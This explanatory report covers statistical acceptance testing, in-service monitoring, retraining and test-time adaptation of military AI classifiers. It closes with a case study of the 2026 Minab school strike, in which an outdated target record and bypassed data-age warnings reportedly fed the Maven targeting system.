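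The standard format made this kind of mistake easier by removing the signs of where the conclusion came from. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports officials' complaint that the government has no single standard for checking AI-produced information. A modest first step would be to name in every report the software behind each conclusion and the documents or sensor readings it used. The officials who stopped the boarding had to find these details themselves while aircraft were already in the air.

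## Accepting the system for use and keeping it current

The officials who stopped the boarding had to check a machine's conclusion at the last minute. An armed force can do much of this checking earlier, when it decides whether to accept a classifier. It has to check again as the weather, the sensors and the enemy's equipment change.

### How much a clean test supports

Suppose a classifier makes no errors in $n$ independent trials. If its true error rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

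$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the error rate is about 10% after 30 error-free trials, 1% after 300, and 0.1% after 3,000.

Showing that the error rate is below 1% takes 299 trials with no errors, 473 with one error or 628 with two. The tester has to choose one of these plans in advance, because testing until the totals look good gives a bad classifier extra chances to pass. If the contractor fixes a fault halfway through, the count starts again, since the earlier trials tested a different classifier.

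The trials also have to be independent. If 300 radar images show ten vehicles 30 times each, and the classifier gets either all or none of a vehicle's images right, the test contains only ten independent trials, and the bound rises from 1% to 26%.

A bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If 285 of the 300 clean trials took place in summer and 15 in snow, the bound for snow alone is 18%. A buyer who wants to show an error rate below 1% in each of 20 conditions needs 299 clean trials in each, or 5,980 in total. The earlier example had six conditions with four settings each, and showing the same for every combination would take over 1.2 million clean trials.

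These totals apply only if the buyer rejects the classifier unless it passes in every condition. If the buyer approves it for whichever conditions it passes, a bad classifier has 20 chances to pass by luck. Keeping the chance of any wrong approval below 5% then requires 597 error-free trials per condition.

Requiring zero errors also rejects good classifiers. A classifier with a true error rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance of completing 299 trials without an error, but only about a 1 in 400 chance of doing so in all 20 conditions. With 628 trials per condition and up to two errors allowed in each, it would pass all 20 about 59% of the time.

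Missed threats and false alarms need separate bounds. The false-alarm bound is much easier to establish because civil air traffic can supply the 30,000 harmless tracks needed to show a rate below one in 10,000. No test range can supply 300 real enemy missiles, and 12 live firings with no missed threats give an upper bound of 22% on the miss rate. Simulated missiles can make up the shortfall, but the bound then describes performance on simulated missiles. The bound is weaker still because the calculation assumes that conditions arise at random, while opponents look for those in which the classifier fails.

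### What the rules require

The main US rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so it may not apply to planning software that is separate from any weapon. It requires realistic testing against opponents who adapt, including analysis of unanticipated behaviour in complex surroundings. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement as its commander intended must break it off or ask an operator for further input. After a software change, developers must repeat earlier tests, known as regression tests, to check that the change has not broken anything. New or revised operating states need further testing.

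The Pentagon issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024 and a guidebook on developmental testing in February 2025. Both treat testing as continuing after a system enters service.

British policy from June 2022 requires the Ministry of Defence to keep reviewing and testing a system's performance limits, particularly if the system learns in use or moves to a new context. The directive JSP 936, issued in November 2024, turns that policy into instructions for project teams. NATO's 2021 principles, kept in its revised AI strategy of July 2024, call for explicit, well-defined uses and for testing within those uses throughout a system's life. Operators must also be able to switch a system off if it behaves in unintended ways.

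None of these texts sets a maximum error rate or a number of trials, so the buyer has to put both in the contract. The British policy is the most explicit about moving unchanged software to a new place. This matters because such a move can reduce a classifier's accuracy more than a software update can. In the ATRNet-STAR tests, changing only the terrain cut one model's accuracy from 96% to about 20%.

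The Pentagon has fewer people to check compliance than when it wrote the directive. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that oversees the services' operational tests to shrink from 94 staff to 46. His January 2026 AI strategy lists testing and certification among the barriers to rapid fielding and created a board that can waive requirements not set by law. Because policy is changing quickly, a buyer should confirm which version of each policy document applies on the day of acceptance.

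### Monitoring in service

After acceptance, a unit can compare current data with the test data and investigate any change. It can monitor inputs, for example through the share of contacts that the OOD detector flags, and outputs, such as the share that get each label.

Suppose the detector normally flags 1% of contacts. In a batch of 1,000, the unit should expect about 10 flags, typically varying by about 3 either way, so it might set an alarm at 20 flags. If the underlying flag rate rises to 3%, nearly every batch will trigger the alarm. If it rises only to 1.5%, about one batch in eight will. Running more tests produces more false alarms. A unit that checks 50 measurements every day, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, will get two or three false alarms a day and soon stop checking them.

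An alarm on the inputs does not by itself mean that conditions have changed, because a new mix of classes also changes the inputs. The overall distribution of readings is a weighted sum over the classes:

$$P(x) = \sum_k \pi_k\, P(x \mid k)$$

Under label shift only the class shares $\pi_k$ change, so some mix of the old class distributions must still fit the new data. Suppose airliners' echoes are 10% weak, 30% medium and 60% strong, and missiles' are 60% weak, 30% medium and 10% strong. If the latest echoes are 20% weak, 30% medium and 50% strong, a mix of one missile to four airliners fits exactly. If they are 20% weak, 50% medium and 30% strong, no mix fits, because any mix of the two classes has 30% medium echoes, so either a known class now looks different or a new kind of object has appeared.

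However, a good fit does not prove that there has been an influx of missiles, because rain that changed the airliners' own echoes to 20%, 30% and 50% would look exactly the same. To rule this out, the unit can look separately at contacts whose identity it knows, such as airliners that broadcast it.

| What the unit observes | More likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| More OOD flags, and identified airliners look different | Weather, clutter or a sensor fault | Measure the error rates again and refer more contacts |
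| More OOD flags, but identified airliners look normal | A new class | Examine the flagged contacts for a common type |
| A new mix of labels, with flags and identified airliners normal | Changed base rates | Estimate the prior again |
| A new mix of labels, and identified airliners look different | Changed appearance, perhaps with changed base rates | Leave the prior alone until the error rates are known |

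True labels would measure accuracy more directly, but they arrive late. If it takes six weeks to establish what a contact was, and the first snow falls on 1 December, the first figures for accuracy in snow arrive in mid-January. The labels are also a biased sample, because crews investigate alarms far more often than contacts the classifier dismissed.

Checking a random sample of dismissed contacts reduces this bias but may not reveal missed threats. If 300 dismissed contacts all prove harmless, the unit can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of dismissed contacts are threats. But if only one contact in 1,000 is a threat, even a classifier that missed every threat would stay below 1%. The unit therefore has to measure the detection rate with known targets, such as its own aircraft flying attack profiles or simulated echoes fed into the radar.

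### Retraining and adding classes

If monitoring shows that the classifier fails in snow, developers can retrain it on snowy images. Training only on the new images can reduce accuracy on the old ones, so they normally mix the two. Any field images they add to the training set can no longer serve as test images.

A new version can score higher overall and still introduce new errors. Suppose the old and new versions label the same 1,000 images, and the new one corrects 30 errors but makes 10 others. Its accuracy is two percentage points higher, but the buyer still needs to look at those ten images. If they all show ambulances labelled as missile launchers, the old version may be safer. Retraining also changes the model's features and probabilities, so the developer has to rebuild the detector's reference set, reset its threshold, recheck calibration and, if the class mix has changed, update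 the hidden prior.

Retraining a classifier on its own confident labels requires no experts, but it can reinforce the classifier's errors. If the classifier confidently labels a new type of crane as a missile launcher, each round of training adds more cranes to the "missile launcher" examples.

Adding a class is hardest just after a new weapon appears, when the class is most needed but few images of the weapon exist. A developer with eight images of a new drone can average their features and assign a new image to the drone class if its features are closer to that average than to any other class's average. This needs no retraining, but it works only if the network's existing features distinguish the drone from known classes. Testing the new class is even harder, because if the developer uses four of the eight images to compute the average and the other four to test it, a perfect result is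 still consistent with an error rate of up to 53%.

Developers can make better use of the few available experts by asking them to label the images the classifier is least certain about, a method called active learning. These labels are good for training but unsuitable for estimating accuracy or base rates, because developers chose the images for being difficult.

### Letting the classifier adapt by itself

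Test-time adaptation updates a network during use, with no labels at all. A widely used method called Tent relies on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the network's probabilities are:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

With two classes, probabilities of 60% and 40% have an entropy of 0.67, and 90% and 10% have an entropy of 0.33. Tent processes a batch of inputs, calculates the entropy, and adjusts a small set of the network's internal numbers to lower it. If most of the labels are right, as they might be for tanks under light snow, this update tends to correct the rest. If the network has labelled a batch of combine harvesters as tanks, the same update makes it more confident in those wrong labels.

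Newer methods are designed to filter out unfamiliar inputs before updating. Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, found that these filters work imperfectly. In one experiment, they gave a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs versions of those photographs degraded by noise, blur and similar effects. Half of each batch consisted of equally degraded images of house numbers, which belong to none of the network's classes.

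| Method | Accuracy on familiar classes | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.7% | 0.78 | 79% |
| Tent | 85.3% | 0.70 | 83% |
| OSTTA | 85.1% | 0.74 | 80% |
| SoTTA | 86.3% | 0.68 | 89% |
| UniEnt | 84.6% | 0.87 | 61% |

SoTTA, which updates only on confident predictions, had the highest accuracy but was the worst at detecting house numbers. A buyer who compared only accuracy would have chosen it. UniEnt improved both accuracy and detection by making the network less confident on inputs it classified as unfamiliar. But UniEnt's filter still let through 23% of the house numbers, and OSTTA's let through 47%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

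The methods did much worse on a harder test with 1,000 classes, severe degradation and unfamiliar objects similar to the familiar ones. Without adaptation, accuracy was 18.2%. Tent reduced it to 9.6% even with no unfamiliar images, probably because errors accumulated over a long run without a network reset. When half of each batch was unfamiliar, Tent's accuracy fell to 5.6%. UniEnt and OSTTA raised accuracy to 35–39% in the same conditions, but their AUROCs were 0.50 and 0.43, no better than guessing.

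Li and Shelhamer also tested bursts of batches containing only unfamiliar images, which may be closer to what a radar would receive when a swarm of new drones arrives. On average, the network became more confident on these images, although none of its labels could be right. The average change was small compared with the variation between batches.

The researchers replaced softmax with a separate probability for each class, so that all the probabilities could be low at once. In the first experiment, this raised Tent's AUROC from 0.70 to 0.83 with almost no loss of accuracy. On the harder test, the AUROC stayed at about 0.45.

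These experiments used ordinary photographs, and at least a quarter of the images in each mixed test were unfamiliar, a far higher share than most sensors would encounter. In military use, an opponent could also send decoys to steer the classifier's updates. Adaptation also undermines acceptance testing, because 50 ships that started with identical classifiers would have 50 different, untested ones after a week at sea. It is safer to collect the data aboard, compute the update ashore, run the regression tests and then send every ship the same new version.

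### The school at Minab

A classifier can be up to date while the records used with it are years out of date. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) cites Drop Site News's count of at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed.

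The building had once been part of the neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New York Times (2026) established from satellite images that it had been fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. The images also showed three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls.

The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump at first blamed Iran. But a preliminary military inquiry found that US forces had struck the school by mistake, and NPR confirmed this finding. According to The New York Times, officers at US Central Command created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The agency's coding still marked the building as a military target.

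The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst recorded the change in 2019, using a tool with no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late. Analysts reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) made the same complaint in a letter to Hegseth, writing that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

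Officials reportedly relied on satellite imagery that was seven years old and did not show the school. But NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* describes a commercial image from 2018 that already showed a football pitch and brightly painted walls. The reviewers may have had a poorer image, or they may have seen the base they expected in a good one.

The software also warned its users that the data was old. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that senior commanders bypassed warnings in the databases for "expediency", and that two sources said this contributed directly to the strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says the alerts were part of the platform staff use to develop targets.

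#### An old record as a prior

The database entry worked as a prior. Reviewers began with a strong belief that the building was military, and they had little recent evidence to change it.

Suppose reviewers treat an entry listing a building as military as 99% reliable, whatever its age. They then see a playground and separate entrances, which are 50 times as probable at a civilian site as at a military one. The odds that the building is military fall from 99 to 1 to about 2 to 1, a probability of 66%. Now suppose the entry was correct when made, but 2% of military sites pass to civilian use each year. After ten years, only 82% of such entries are still correct, and the same evidence lowers the probability to about 8%. These figures are invented, but they show how much the result can depend on reducing confidence in a record as it ages.

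Repeated reviews did not help because they were not independent. The New Indian Express describes the same wrong assumption passing through checks by intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. If three approvals are each five times as probable for a real military site as for any other site, a commander who treats them as separate evidence will raise the odds that the site is military 125-fold. Those odds should not rise at all if all three reviewers relied on the same entry.

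#### What part the software played

The dispute over Minab is about whether Maven and the language models connected to it made a human error more likely to end in a strike. No public account describes a trained model classifying an image of the school as military, so a classifier error has not been proven.

Early accounts blamed people. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials and others familiar with the campaign, who said the compound would have come from a target list that people had compiled over decades. Software that compares old and new satellite images would normally have examined the site only if a human reviewer had noticed something odd, and it is unclear whether anyone requested that comparison. Officials also told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause. There was a precedent in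 1999, when US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA relied on outdated maps and supplied wrong target data.

Other reporting gives Maven a larger role in the campaign. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) says that Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. In September, Bloomberg published an account of the unreleased Pentagon inquiry, with more than two dozen current and former officials as sources. NDTV's summary of that account says that the school's uncorrected record went into Maven, which recommended the site as a target for the first day. It also says that some Centcom staff relied too heavily on the system and expected it to flag outdated intelligence.

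Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was primarily responsible for data quality. They added that users of such tools often come to expect more than the contract covers.

The two accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. People failed to correct the record, and people later trusted a system that apparently had not been built to catch the mistake. Bloomberg's sources spoke when the inquiry was mostly complete, so their account deserves more weight on what happened inside Centcom. But it relies on anonymous officials, and it describes staff relying too heavily on the system rather than a malfunction.

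It is harder to say whether the strike would have happened without Maven. The old entry could have led to the same mistake if planners had worked on paper, as happened in Belgrade. But US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, after only days of final review. If planners had needed hours for work that Maven did in minutes, they might have chosen fewer targets, although nobody can know whether they would have left out the school.

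Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this error, since an internet search could have revealed the school. A search might well have done so, but nobody is known to have run one. Shabibi writes that there is no evidence that AI targeting in the Maven programme as a whole reduced harm or made strikes more accurate.

Cuts had also shrunk Centcom's civilian-harm team, whose job was to look for such mistakes, from ten people to one. No specialist from the team reviewed the site, and the rules did not require one to. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

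#### Learning from the error

Minab also shows how slowly a true label can reach those who need it. The military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit, according to an official who spoke to the Associated Press (2026). Within a week, two stages of damage assessment pointed to US responsibility. By early July nobody had ordered the usual third stage, in which analysts examine all the available intelligence, though a US official said the independent inquiry was meant to replace that stage. Cohen's sources said that Centcom let only a handful of officers see what witnesses had told investigators, although commanders still carrying out strikes could have used it.

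Investigators submitted their findings on the Iran school strike in April. In mid-October, senior officials intended to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force the report's release.

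Palantir has since changed Maven so that it can re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Some targeting experts also want automatic checks against public maps, to bring in evidence from outside the military's records. Neither change would have been enough if commanders had bypassed the new warnings as they reportedly bypassed the old ones. A stricter design would remove a target from the strike list once its record passed a set age, and restore it only after an analyst had checked a recent image.

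A commander with too little time to check 1,000 targets could check a random sample before approving the list. If 299 sampled entries were all current, the commander could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the entries on the list were out of date. Up to nine targets could still be wrong, so a sample could justify rejecting a bad list but could not replace checking each building before a strike.
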